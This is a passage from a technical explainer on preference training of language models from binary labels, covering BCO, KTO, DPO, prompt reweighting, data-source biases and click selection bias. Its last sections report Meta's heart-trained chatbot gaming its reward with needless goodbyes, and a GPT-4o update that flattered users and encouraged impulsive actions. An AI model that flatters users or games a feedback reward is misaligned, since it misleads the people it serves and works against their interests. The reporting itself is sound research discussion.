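All three remove the prompt-mix term. Matching to the bad set puts most of the weight on coding, but it relies heavily on the 200 good coding completions, which the model may memorise. The half-and-half mix has a largest weight of 2.5 and loses the least information from the smaller of the two effective samples. In this example it is also the mix of prompts that received a label. It looks like the better choice for a service whose users care about writing and coding equally, though this argument rests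 on the algebra, and the weights might work out differently in training.

None of these options adds information about how to write better code. For that, the developer needs more good coding answers. People or a stronger model could write them, or the developer could sample the same model several times on the prompts where it failed and have someone pick out the successes. Good answers to those prompts would also make the two sets more similar and the weights less extreme.

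### The experiments in the 2024 preprint

To test distribution matching, Jung and colleagues varied the share of prompts that had both a good and a bad label. When only 25% of the prompts had both, KTO and BCO without matching performed worse than the starting model on one of the tasks. A mismatch between the prompts with good labels and those with bad labels can therefore make a model worse, not just slow its training. This is a serious warning for anyone who trains on raw clicks, although it comes from one task at the most extreme setting mentioned here.

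The share of prompts with both labels only indirectly measures the mismatch that matching can correct. If 1,000 prompts have both labels and one label is removed at random from 750 of them, only 25% still have both, but good and bad labels are spread over the same topics as before. A classifier trained on prompt embeddings could not separate good examples from bad ones, so it would give every bad example a weight of about 1. If the removed labels are instead mostly the bad ones for writing and the good ones for coding, the classifier can separate them and the weights can help. Datasets with the same share of prompts with both labels may therefore differ in how much damage one-sided prompts do and how much matching helps.

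Jung and colleagues also ran an ablation, removing parts of the method to see what they contribute. The full method scored 16.16%, and the other versions scored 12.18%, 13.75% and 14.84%. The full method's lead over the next best version is small, at 1.32 points. A score near 15% on 500 test prompts has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so a gap of this size would be good evidence of a real difference only if the test were several times larger or the models' results on individual prompts were closely correlated.

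Another comparison concerned the classifier that estimates the weights. Jung and colleagues tried a single classifier and an ensemble of eight, whose combined estimate should depend less on the errors of any one of them. The ensemble did better, but the preprint gives two different sets of figures for it:

| Where in the preprint | One classifier | Eight classifiers | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 21.59% | 25.09% | 3.50 points |
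| Table | 14.60% | 16.16% | 1.56 points |

The table is more likely to be right, because its figure for eight classifiers matches the full method's score in the ablation. The numbers in the text may come from an earlier run or a different test.

If the table is right, it weakens the case for matching with a single classifier. With one classifier, the full method scored 14.60%, slightly less than the 14.84% of the best reduced version. This difference is far too small to show that matching with one classifier does harm. But the improvement in the ablation seems to depend on having eight classifiers, so a developer who uses only one may not get it. That would be consistent with the odds being sensitive to small errors, since noisy weights can do as much harm as the mismatch they correct.

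The preprint's results are stronger evidence that mismatched prompts are a problem than that these weights solve it. The drop below the starting model is hard to dismiss, but the gain from the complete method is small and depends on how well the weights are estimated.

### What changed in the published version

The version that Jung and colleagues published at ACL in 2025 omits distribution matching and the experiments that tested it. They don't explain the change, but they replaced the tests on mismatched prompts with the experiments on HelpSteer2.

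HelpSteer2 has a milder form of the same mismatch, because almost a quarter of its prompts have only bad labels. If every prompt were treated separately, exact matching would give those labels a weight of zero and the other bad labels a weight of 1.59. This would discard about 3,280 of the 8,860 bad labels, or 37%, and leave a dataset of pairs. Oversampling the good completions doesn't affect this, because it repeats the same prompts. BCO's results on HelpSteer2 therefore come from data that doesn't meet the condition of the theorem. That is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants to leave out matching, but every HelpSteer2 prompt with a good label also has a bad one, so the good and bad prompts overlap much more than they would in a live service.

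In the published paper, Jung and colleagues name the lack of real-world benchmarks with binary annotations as the main limitation of their research. This lack matters especially for distribution matching, because researchers who split preference pairs have to create the mismatch themselves, and the result depends on how they do it. A convincing test would need real clicks, a record of prompts that nobody rated, and separate evaluations for topics where the model was strong and topics where it was weak.

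No later work appears to have tested distribution matching on language models, and the technique is easy to miss. Ma and colleagues explain BCO in 2026 without mentioning prompt weights. Most comparisons that cite the 2025 paper will probably leave them out too, so their "BCO" results will be for the method without matching.

### Distribution matching in TRL

The technique is still available as an option in TRL. Hugging Face's documentation for the BCO trainer calls it "underlying distribution matching" (UDM), repeats the example of the model that is better at writing than at coding, and recommends turning it on if the good and bad labels come from very different prompts. Without it, the trainer does not correct for differences in prompts.

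To turn it on, a developer supplies an embedding function and its tokenizer. The documentation's example averages the embedding model's output over all the tokens of a prompt, and an example script on Hugging Face does the same with nomic-embed-text-v1.5, the model used in the preprint. The trainer then fits a classifier, by default on 1,024 prompts. The documentation doesn't mention an ensemble, or whether the classifier corrects for unequal numbers of good and bad labels. Without that correction, the weights could be wrong by a constant factor, so the installed version is worth checking if the data is uneven.

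TRL also limits the weight of each bad example, by default to between 0.5 and 10. In the writing and coding example, this raises the weight of bad code from 0.25 to 0.5. The 800 bad coding completions then have a total weight of 400, so writing makes up 67% of the weighted bad set, compared with 80% of the good set.

The effect of the limits varies with the size of the mismatch. Assume 1,000 bad examples, accurate weights, and a share of coding among the bad labels equal to the share of writing among the good ones:

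| Writing among good labels | Writing among bad labels | Same after weighting, with TRL's limits | Effective bad examples, no limits | Effective bad examples, TRL's limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 60% | 857 | 857 |
| 70% | 30% | 67% | 568 | 610 |
| 80% | 20% | 67% | 308 | 424 |
| 90% | 10% | 67% | 123 | 219 |
| 95% | 5% | 51% | 55 | 182 |

Without the limits, the share of writing after weighting would equal the share in the first column. With them, it never exceeds two thirds in this example, and it drops to about half at the largest mismatch because the upper limit also reduces the weight of bad writing from 19 to 10. TRL's default settings therefore correct a small mismatch completely but a large one only partly.

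In return, the training signal is less noisy and the coding failures keep more of their influence. The lower limit also stops the trainer from discarding prompts that have only bad labels, which exact matching would discard on HelpSteer2. It is unclear whether this is a good compromise, because there are no published tests of these values. Developers can change them, for example by lowering the minimum to 0.25 to get exact matching in the writing and coding example.

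A project that depends on the feature should also pin the version of TRL it uses, because BCO is in the library's experimental module, and *TRL* (von Werra, Belkada and colleagues, 2020) warns that anything in that module may change or disappear in any release without notice. The calculation is short enough to do outside the library, by embedding the prompts, fitting the classifier, and storing one weight for each bad example before training starts. This also lets the developer choose a different target mix of prompts, and read the bad examples with the largest weights to check whether those weights are justified.

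## Which model wrote the completions, and how far apart they are in quality

Pairing balances the labels and the prompts, but not the sources of the completions. If one model wrote all the good completions and another wrote all the bad ones, a classifier can get most of the labels right by recognising which model wrote each completion.

### What pairing leaves in

DPO has the same weakness. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, prove that when the chosen and rejected completions of a prompt are independent draws, the model that minimises the DPO loss is

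$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y|x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y|x)}{\pi_l(y|x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

where π_w and π_l are the distributions of chosen and rejected completions. The implicit reward is therefore log(π_w/π_l) plus a constant for each prompt. In the earlier notation π_w and π_l are p⁺(y|x) and p⁻(y|x), so BCE and DPO aim for the same ratio, except that BCE fixes the constant at zero. (In the earlier case of 100 people comparing the same two egg answers, the draws weren't independent, which is why the two optima differed.)

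Suppose a large model writes all the good completions and a small one all the bad ones. The large model is correct 70% of the time and uses bullet points in 80% of its answers. For the small model the figures are 60% and 30%. If formatting and correctness are unrelated within each model, the ideal scores are:

| Answer | From correctness | From bullet points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, bullets | 0.15 | 0.98 | 1.13 |
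| Wrong, bullets | −0.29 | 0.98 | 0.69 |
| Correct, no bullets | 0.15 | −1.25 | −1.10 |
| Wrong, no bullets | −0.29 | −1.25 | −1.54 |

Either loss would favour a wrong answer with bullet points over a correct one without them.

*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for how well such a feature identifies the chosen answer. If the two models show the feature at rates p_c and p_r, someone who sees only that feature can pick the chosen answer in ½ + ½|p_c − p_r| of pairs. That is 75% for the bullet points and 55% for correctness. The formula also holds for binary labels when there are equal numbers of good and bad completions. Calling every bulleted answer good and every other answer bad is right for 80% of the good completions and 70% of the bad ones, or 75% overall. Collecting more data doesn't help, because the difference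 comes from the models themselves. A feature can be equally common in both models' answers across the whole dataset and still help identify which model wrote an answer within a subject, for example if the large model uses more bullet points in maths and fewer in coding.

These differences are large in practice. Curci and colleagues generated answers with several pairs of models from the same family. Gemma-2-27B's answer was longer than Gemma-2-9B's for 87% of prompts, and Qwen3-4B's was longer than Qwen3-0.6B's for 82%. OLMo-2 pairs showed almost no such bias, but formatting still separated them. On maths problems, a simple classifier that saw only 11 formatting features, and not length, reached an AUROC of 83% for one OLMo-2 pair and 100% for another pair of models. (AUROC is the chance that the classifier ranks a random chosen answer above a random rejected one.)

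Sometimes training should teach the model what is distinctive about one author's writing, as when Ma and colleagues labelled one user's texts good and other people's bad. When the goal is to improve general quality, differences between authors are a distraction.

### The same completions with different labels

Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, trained on the same completions under two labelling rules. For each of 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, Gemma-2-9B wrote one answer and Mistral-7B the other. In one dataset a reward model chose the better answer, and in the other Gemma's answer, from the stronger model, always won. They trained two models with DPO and measured win rates on Arena-Hard and on AlpacaEval, another benchmark of general instructions, here with a correction for answer length:

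| Labels | Llama-2-7B, AlpacaEval | Llama-2-7B, Arena-Hard | Llama-3.2-1B, AlpacaEval | Llama-3.2-1B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 12.57 | 8.90 | 14.15 | 10.88 |
| Reward model decides | 14.13 | 10.55 | 20.01 | 13.61 |
| Gemma always wins | 13.26 | 6.68 | 10.31 | 14.94 |

When Gemma always won, two of the four scores fell below the starting model's. The trained models had picked up stylistic habits, such as using more emojis. Huang and Goyal also had GPT-4o-mini name the most prominent differences between answers before and after training. For Llama-3.2, 34% of these differences were improvements in qualities such as helpfulness when the reward model set the labels, compared with 23% when Gemma always won.

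The reward model scored Gemma's answer higher in about 70% of pairs, so the two datasets label about 30% of pairs differently. If emojis don't affect the reward model's choices, these pairs shrink the difference in emoji use between chosen and rejected answers to 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 of its size under the fixed rule. The fixed rule also gets more labels wrong, at least by the reward model's standard, so style may not account for the whole loss. Both effects would apply to binary labels too, since splitting the pairs leaves the answers and their labels unchanged.

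### Answers from the model in training and from other models

Completions sampled from the model being trained are called on-policy, and those from other models or from people are off-policy. Both completions in an on-policy pair come from the same model, so style reveals much less about which one is labelled good. Training on them also changes the probability of text the model was already likely to write. However, Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025) prove in *PILAF* that sampling both answers straight from the current model leaves DPO's gradient misaligned with the true objective.

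In Huang and Goyal's experiments, models mostly did better when trained on pairs in which one model wrote both completions than on mixed pairs. Llama-2-7B scored 22.36 on AlpacaEval with its own pairs, 15.89 with Gemma's, 15.49 with Mistral's and 14.13 with mixed pairs. Llama-3.2-1B did best with Gemma's pairs, scoring 24.57, compared with 22.80 with its own. The comparison favours the single-model datasets, which paired the best and worst of five samples, while the mixed dataset had one sample from each model. Some of the gain may therefore come from better chosen answers.

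Pan and colleagues started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, and added on-policy rejected answers to an off-policy dataset. A 10% share raised the length-corrected AlpacaEval score from 34.5 to 39.4 when the chosen answers were good, but only from 25.8 to 27.7 when they were poor.

Some experiments have included binary losses. In *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind NCA, compared DPO, BCO and KTO on two kinds of data. One was Nectar, a dataset of ranked answers by various models. The other consisted of the trained model's own answers to UltraFeedback prompts. These are win rates against GPT-4:

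| Starting model | Completions | Benchmark | DPO | BCO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-SFT | Other models' | AlpacaEval 2 | 33.74 | 24.96 | 24.50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-SFT | Other models' | Arena-Hard | 60.25 | 58.16 | 53.40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Its own | AlpacaEval 2 | 64.22 | 61.17 | 60.35 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Its own | Arena-Hard | 75.88 | 73.45 | 71.19 |

BCO trails DPO on AlpacaEval by 8.8 points when trained on other models' completions and by 3.1 when trained on the model's own. On Arena-Hard the gap barely changes. The starting model and the prompts also changed between these settings, so the results don't show whether binary losses cope worse with other models' completions.

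D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, kept the starting model and the prompts fixed. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with five methods, including DPO and KTO, on four datasets that share 32,000 prompts:

- two of the model's own answers, ranked by GPT-4-turbo
- two answers by other models, already ranked in UltraFeedback
- the model's own answer as the rejected one, and GPT-4-turbo's answer as the chosen one
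- the model's own answer as the rejected one, and GPT-4-turbo's light revision of it as the chosen one

The revisions gave the best results of the four. They and the independent GPT-4-turbo answers both come from the stronger model, but the revisions share more of their words with the rejected answers (43% overlap compared with 24%). Using a strong model to write the good answers was therefore not enough to get the best results, and having fewer incidental differences between good and bad answers helped.

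Thumbs-up data starts out on-policy, because users rate what the deployed model wrote. It becomes partly off-policy when the service updates the model and keeps the old ratings. Suppose the old version received 600 thumbs-up and 400 thumbs-down, and the new one 800 and 200. The odds of a good label are then 1.5 for the old version and 4 for the new one, which raises the ideal score of anything typical of the new version by up to log(4/1.5) ≈ 0.98. If the new version opens every answer with "Great question!", training will reinforce the phrase even if no user liked it. A developer can avoid this by balancing good and bad labels within each version.

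### The quality of the good answer and the size of the gap

A pair can be informative because its chosen answer is excellent or because its rejected answer is much worse. To separate the two, Pan and colleagues gave each prompt five answers, ranked from best to worst by a reward model, and trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT with DPO on different combinations. On 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts the results were:

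| Chosen | Rejected | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | GSM8K (maths) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 12.7 | 76.8 |
| Best | Worst | 36.5 | 80.4 |
| Best | Low | 34.5 | 80.8 |
| Best | Medium | 34.2 | 80.2 |
| Best | High | 33.6 | 79.0 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 | 79.5 |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7 | 78.6 |
| Low | Worst | 25.8 | 79.3 |

Changing the rejected answer moved the AlpacaEval score by at most 2.9 points, while changing the chosen answer moved it by 10.7. Maths scores barely changed in either case. In a further test, widening the quality gap between chosen and rejected answers while keeping the chosen answers the same added 0.8 to 1.4 points. Improving the chosen answers while keeping the gap constant added 7.1 to 8.7.

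The finding should also hold for binary losses, if anything more strongly, because BCE always pushes the model towards a completion labelled good, even a poor one, whatever it is paired with. But this is inferred from the loss function, and these experiments used only DPO.

Gaps in quality do matter when they are small. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) sampled 200 answers per prompt from the model to be trained, scored them with a reward model, and treated the scores as normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ. For each prompt they picked seven answers: the lowest-scoring, the highest-scoring, and those scoring nearest to μ − 2σ, μ − σ, μ, μ + σ and μ + 2σ. They then used DPO to train four models on each of the 21 possible pairings.

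Pairing a chosen completion at μ + 2σ with a rejected one at μ − 2σ worked best in most cases. It gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct a length-corrected AlpacaEval score of 48.18%, about 3 points more than the usual practice of pairing the highest with the lowest. The score was only 34.63% when the rejected completion was at μ + σ instead. Training on the highest–lowest pairs gave the lowest training loss, so Xiao and colleagues suspect overfitting.

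Their lower-compute recipe rejects the lowest of five random samples instead of an answer at μ − 2σ. For a normal distribution, the lowest of five is on average only 1.16σ below the mean, so if the recipe works, the exact position of the rejected answer can't be critical.

The μ + 2σ against μ + σ result suggests that the cut-off between good and bad needs care in binary data. An answer at μ + σ is better than 84% of what the model writes, but splitting that pair into separate labelled examples would label it bad. Keeping only clearly good and clearly bad completions follows the same logic as using pairs that are far apart in quality. Whether two standard deviations is the right distance for BCO or KTO is an open question.

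Huang and Goyal combined the gap with the amount of irrelevant difference. Their measure, the distance-calibrated reward margin (DCRM), is

$$\text{DCRM}=\frac{\sigma(r_\Delta)-0.5}{e_\Delta+p_\Delta+1}$$

where r_Δ is the difference in reward-model score, e_Δ the number of tokens someone would have to edit to turn one answer into the other, and p_Δ the difference between their log-probabilities under the reference model. Take a pair with r_Δ = 0.04, e_Δ = 400 and p_Δ = 100, and another with 0.03, 150 and 50. The second has the smaller margin but nearly twice the DCRM, because more of the difference between its answers is a difference in quality.

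Across the DPO datasets, average DCRM had a correlation of 0.59 with improvement on AlpacaEval, compared with 0.43 for the margin alone. Using DCRM to choose pairs from existing samples raised Llama-3.2-1B's score from 20.01 to 24.53 on the mixed Gemma and Mistral data, although the new pairs came from a larger pool of candidates. Choosing pairs by small distance alone did badly because it also removes useful differences.

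DCRM needs two answers to the same prompt. A developer with unpaired labels can still apply the idea to the two classes as a whole by training a small classifier on length and formatting alone. If this classifier predicts the labels well, the language model can probably use the same shortcut.

### Hard negatives

A hard negative is a rejected completion that is hard for the model to distinguish from a good one. Chen and colleagues select hard negatives during training by sampling from a prompt's candidate answers with probability proportional to e^r̂, where r̂ is the implicit reward, so bad answers with a high reward come up more often. DPO gives pairs containing these answers more weight, so they produce larger updates. When Llama-3.1-8B-SFT was trained on Nectar, the method achieved win rates of 35.84% on AlpacaEval and 63.77% on Arena-Hard, compared with 33.74% and 60.25% for DPO with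 random rejected answers. Always taking the candidate with the lowest reward did worse and varied more between runs.

BCO already gives bad completions more weight as their rewards rise, while KTO gives little weight to the hardest. Selecting hard negatives might therefore add less to BCO than to DPO, and could be partly wasted on KTO. Chen and colleagues didn't combine their selection method with BCO or KTO.

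A rejected answer can be too similar to the chosen one. When the rejected answer was a copy of the chosen one with two tokens swapped, the DPO model's AlpacaEval win rate was 1.08%, compared with 23.62% when the rejected answer was picked at random from candidates that included the copy. Almost every token is the same in both texts, so DPO can widen the difference between their rewards while both texts become improbable. BCE would resist this, and BCO would resist it less, because δ falls along with the rewards.

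### Learning from two weak answers

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) propose in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that a pair of answers can improve a model even if both are worse than what it already writes. They call the difference in quality between the two answers the delta. They claim that supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers doesn't help, but that preference training on the pairs takes the model beyond the quality of those answers.

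They first tested this on something they could count, the number of bold section headings in an answer. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote 5.9 on average:

| Training | Headings per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on answers with 3 | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 chosen over 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 chosen over 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 chosen over a different answer with 3 | 6.1 |

The training data contained no answer with more than three headings, yet the model learned to make nearly every word a heading. Pan and colleagues argue that DPO can't be expected to produce much better answers than the chosen ones. Their formula gives back exactly the chosen distribution when β is 1 and the rejected answers come from the reference model. But when β is 0.1, it raises the ratio of chosen to rejected probabilities to the tenth power, which can push the model well past the chosen distribution.

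In a realistic test, Geng and colleagues used DPO to train Tülu-3-8B-SFT to prefer answers by Qwen-2.5-3B to answers by Qwen-2.5-1.5B. The trained model's average on 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4, about the same as the 63.0 reached with the original Tülu 3 data, which was made using much larger models and GPT-4o as a judge. Training it to prefer the 1.5B model's answers to those of a 0.5B model also raised the average, to 59.3, even though the 1.5B model itself averages only 45.8.

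Geng and colleagues also trained on answers from all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models. A larger delta, the gap in quality between the paired answers, helped until it reached about 0.55 on a five-point scale, and made little difference after that. Two pairings made the trained model worse. In these, the 72B model's answers were chosen over those of the 32B or the 14B model. During that training, the model became less likely to produce either the chosen or the rejected answers, and Geng and colleagues suspect that it was unlearning good behaviour.

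They also prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression. When there are many dimensions, the errors of two weak teachers are mostly orthogonal to the student's own errors, so the rest of the difference between the teachers points in the right direction. This argument applies less well to habits of style, because they push every example the same way.

Curci and colleagues tested that weakness. They took the prompts from a preference dataset built for OLMo-2-1B, whose answers came from many models and had been ranked by a judge. They replaced those answers with ones from a fixed pair of models, always labelling the larger model's answer as chosen. The original data raised OLMo-2-1B's average on four benchmarks by 4.80 points, while the fixed pairs lowered it by 0.14 points on average. Models trained on the fixed pairs were also about 27 percentage points better at telling chosen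 answers from rejected ones, without becoming better at the tasks.

To see whether more authors would help, they drew answers from nine models and ranked the models by benchmark scores instead of judging each answer:

| Model trained | Average gain, single pairs | Average gain, nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.55 | 1.45 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.82 | 2.00 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 0.15 | 0.54 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.14 | 0.06 |

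This supports their explanation for three models out of four, though the gains stayed well below those from judged data. They didn't remove the style differences directly, so the cause isn't proven. The two groups also trained different models on answers from different pairs of models, and Geng and colleagues' improvements on maths are hard to attribute to formatting. Delta learning probably works when quality is the most consistent difference between the two models that wrote the completions, and the heading experiment illustrates what happens when another difference is more consistent.

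Geng and colleagues also report success with SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs pairs but no reference model. For binary losses there is only a theoretical argument. A model that averages 81 headings must have become much less likely to write answers with three, so the chosen answers' implicit rewards were almost certainly negative. BCE and, once its reference point has reached zero, KTO both penalise negative rewards on chosen answers, so they should overshoot less than DPO. BCO may penalise them less, because it can lower δ as the rewards fall. Such a penalty might also have helped with the 72B pairs, where the answers that became less likely were good ones.

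### Two mediocre answers

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues describe a pair in which one answer deserves 8 out of 10 and the other 6, while the model being trained usually writes answers worth 9. Such pairs are common. In UltraFeedback, about 80% of the chosen answers come from models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

Treat the score as the true reward and suppose β log Z(x) is 9. The optimal model's implicit rewards are then 8 − 9 = −1 and 6 − 9 = −3. Both answers should become less probable, the worse one more so. The table compares this outcome with two others:

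| Loss | Rewards 1 and −1 | Rewards −1 and −3 | Rewards −2 and −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.127 | 0.127 | 0.693 |
| BCE, better answer labelled good | 0.627 | 1.362 | 2.254 |
| BCE, both labelled bad | 1.627 | 0.362 | 0.254 |

DPO gives the right outcome the same loss as one where the model writes the 8-out-of-10 answer more often. Its gradient initially raises the probability of the better answer in the pair, so training on pairs can still do harm, but the loss at least allows the right outcome. Labelling the better answer good makes BCE favour the wrong outcome.

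Labelling both answers bad lowers both, as it should, but it also discards their ranking and narrows the gap between them. At rewards of −1 and −3, the better answer has a weight of 0.27 in the gradient and the worse one 0.05, so training pushes the better answer down harder.

BCO's reference point can help if the whole dataset is like this. With the better answers labelled good, δ can fall to −2, so the right outcome no longer has a higher loss than the wrong one. KTO's reference point is clipped at zero, so it can't become negative. If other prompts in the dataset have good answers that are better than the model's own, the shared δ suits neither group.

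D'Oosterlinck and colleagues designed two losses for pairs of known quality. APO-zero makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. Apart from a constant, it is KTO with equal weights and a reference point of zero, so it would also work on single labels. APO-down is meant for chosen answers worse than the model's own, and its loss is σ(r̂_w) − σ(r̂_w − r̂_l). This loss is −0.150, −0.612 and −0.381 for the three outcomes in the table, so it is lowest for the second, which is the desired outcome. On each of their four datasets, one of the two losses gave the best results.

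APO-down needs paired answers, but at the start of training its two terms for the better answer cancel, so its first step only lowers the worse one. A developer with binary labels can imitate this step by labelling the 6-out-of-10 answer bad and leaving out the 8-out-of-10 answer. Another option is to label both bad but weight the worse one more heavily, say 1.5 against 0.5, so that training initially pushes it down three times as strongly as the better one. Both options require knowing that the model can already do better than 8, which a thumbs-up doesn't show. The developer can check by scoring a few of the model's current answers to the same prompts.

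## Labels from users who choose when to click

Even when the labels, prompts and source models are balanced, the data still leaves out the answers that nobody chose to rate. Most users never click, and whether a user does depends on who they are, what they asked and what the model wrote.

Suppose a service gives 10,000 answers and 60% of them please the user. Pleased users click thumbs-up 10% of the time, and displeased users click thumbs-down 2% of the time:

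| | Pleased | Displeased |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 6,000 | 4,000 |
| Chance of a click | 10% | 2% |
| Labels | 600 thumbs-up | 80 thumbs-down |

Good labels make up 88% of the labels, although only 60% of the answers were good. The odds of a good label are 7.5 to 1, five times the odds of a good answer (1.5 to 1), because pleased users are five times as likely to click as displeased users. With the same click rates, a model that pleased only 20% of its users would still get 56% good labels.

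The bias can also go the other way. In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) cite a deployed system where 34% of the feedback was positive but the corrected estimate of good answers was 83%. For both figures to be right, displeased users would have to be about 9.5 times as likely to click as pleased ones. The 83% is an estimate from an earlier publication of theirs, so the true gap may be smaller or larger.

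If the two click rates are the same for every prompt, answer and user, they change only the share of good labels. This distorts a satisfaction report far more than it distorts BCO, because averaging the loss by class removes the effect of that share. The 680 labels then give BCO the same target scores as all 10,000 opinions would, but with more noise. If the click rates vary across prompts, answers or users, they distort the training signal.

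### Answers that attract clicks

Let q(x, y) be the share of users whom answer y to prompt x pleases, and let c⁺(x, y) and c⁻(x, y) be the click rates of the pleased and the displeased. For an unrestricted classifier trained on all the clicks, the best score is

$$s^*(x,y)=\log\frac{q(x,y)}{1-q(x,y)}+\log\frac{c^+(x,y)}{c^-(x,y)}$$

Reweighting by prompt can remove any part of the last term that depends only on the prompt, but not a part that depends on the answer.

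Suppose 1,000 users ask how long to boil an egg and get a cheerful answer, and another 1,000 get a plain one. The plain answer pleases more people. But pleased users click on the cheerful answer 10% of the time and on the plain one only 2% of the time, while displeased users click 2% of the time on either:

| Answer | Pleased | Displeased | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down | Score if everyone clicked | Score from the clicks |
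|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful | 600 | 400 | 60 | 8 | −0.44 | 0.17 |
| Plain | 800 | 200 | 16 | 4 | 0.54 | −0.46 |

The scores in the table are the completion terms, which remain after correcting for the label share and the prompt mix. The clicks reverse the order of the two answers. A prompt weight would multiply the 8 and the 4 by the same number, so it would shift both scores equally and leave the wrong answer ahead.

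Users who click more often also have more influence on the labels. If 10% of users like long answers and click on 20% of what they read, while the other 90% like short answers and click on 1%, the minority supplies 69% of the labels. A developer can correct for this by dividing the weight of each label by that user's overall click rate. The service can measure that rate, but not how often a user clicks *when pleased*, because it doesn't know what users thought when they didn't click.

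### What the counts leave open

Statisticians call such data missing not at random, meaning that the chance of a value being missing depends on the value itself. In the first example, 6% of all answers got a thumbs-up and 0.8% got a thumbs-down. Very different levels of satisfaction fit those numbers exactly:

| True share of pleased users | Click rate when pleased | Click rate when displeased |
|---|---|---|
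| 30% | 20% | 1.1% |
| 60% | 10% | 2% |
| 90% | 6.7% | 8% |

Morandi and Viswanathan face the same ambiguity when they estimate a system's average quality from clicks. Their method groups conversations by topic, estimates the share of good answers in each group, and averages those shares, weighting each topic by how common it is in the full traffic. The simplest version assumes that, within a topic, whether users click doesn't depend on the answer's quality. A fuller version lets click rates depend on quality, but it needs prior assumptions about those rates.

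Morandi and Viswanathan tested the method on UltraFeedback, using simulated clicks and treating GPT-4's scores as the truth. Across biases from 1:1 to 30:1, the raw feedback was wrong by 25 to 43 percentage points. Versions of the method with only weak assumptions about click rates were wrong by 22 to 33 points, and the version with informed assumptions was wrong by 4 to 13. They suggest that an operator can base these assumptions on how often thumbs-up arrive and how far thumbs-down outnumber them. As the table shows, such counts alone can't determine satisfaction, so the estimate's accuracy depends on how accurate the operator's beliefs are about users who don't click.

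More directly, the service can have annotators judge a random sample of answers, whether or not anyone clicked on them. If they judge 500 answers and find 300 good, the true share is about 60%, give or take 4 points. The service can then work out the click rates of 10% and 2%, and weight each thumbs-up by 10 and each thumbs-down by 50 to recover the original 6,000 and 4,000. To correct the order of the cheerful and plain answers, it would need to know that style affects clicks and have separate click rates for each style.

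### Hearts on Meta's chatbot

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a model at Meta on heart emojis that users could attach to the chatbot's messages. About 0.1% of messages received one. The researchers labelled all other messages 0, so a message without a heart counted as bad.

In the first example, this rule would create 9,400 "bad" labels, 5,400 of them from pleased users. It would also worsen the error about the egg answers. The cheerful answer has a 6% chance of a thumbs-up and the plain one 1.6%, so the cheerful answer would score 1.37 higher, compared with 0.63 higher when only real clicks count.

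Meta's method was not BCO, although it used the same BCE loss. Han and colleagues trained a separate reward model, based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, to predict whether a message would get a heart. Its training set had a million examples, and they raised the share with hearts to 10%. They then used reinforcement learning to train a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 on this reward together with rewards for helpfulness and safety, and compared three weights for the heart reward in a live test with at least a million prompts each:

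| Weight on heart reward | Change in heart rate | Helpfulness reward | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

Users often left a heart at the end of a conversation, and messages with "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The model learned this pattern, and at the highest weight it sometimes wrote goodbyes for no reason, turn after turn. Replies from both models trained on hearts also contained about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline's.

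The baseline rate was 0.1%, so the 28% increase amounts to about 280 more hearts per million messages. The live test can't show whether the new model was better or worse for users who didn't click, but the fall in the helpfulness reward is a reason to doubt that it was better. Hearts were most common in emotional and personal conversations. The reward model was poor at separating factual from non-factual answers and sometimes penalised appropriate refusals.

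Hearts do carry some information. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in how often users gave hearts. Han and colleagues also found that users who gave hearts to a larger share of messages on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. But enthusiastic users may both click more and return more, whatever the chatbot writes.

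Meta used a separate reward model, so it could reduce the weight of the heart signal without collecting new data. BCO doesn't allow this when clicks are its only labels. A developer would have to mix in other labelled examples and adjust their weight.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, and encouraged anger and impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

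OpenAI combines several reward signals in reinforcement learning. It believes that the changes in this update together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that user feedback probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because such feedback can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI doesn't name a loss or explain how it turned clicks into a reward. It describes using reward signals to rate the model's new responses, which fits a separate reward model better than BCO or KTO.

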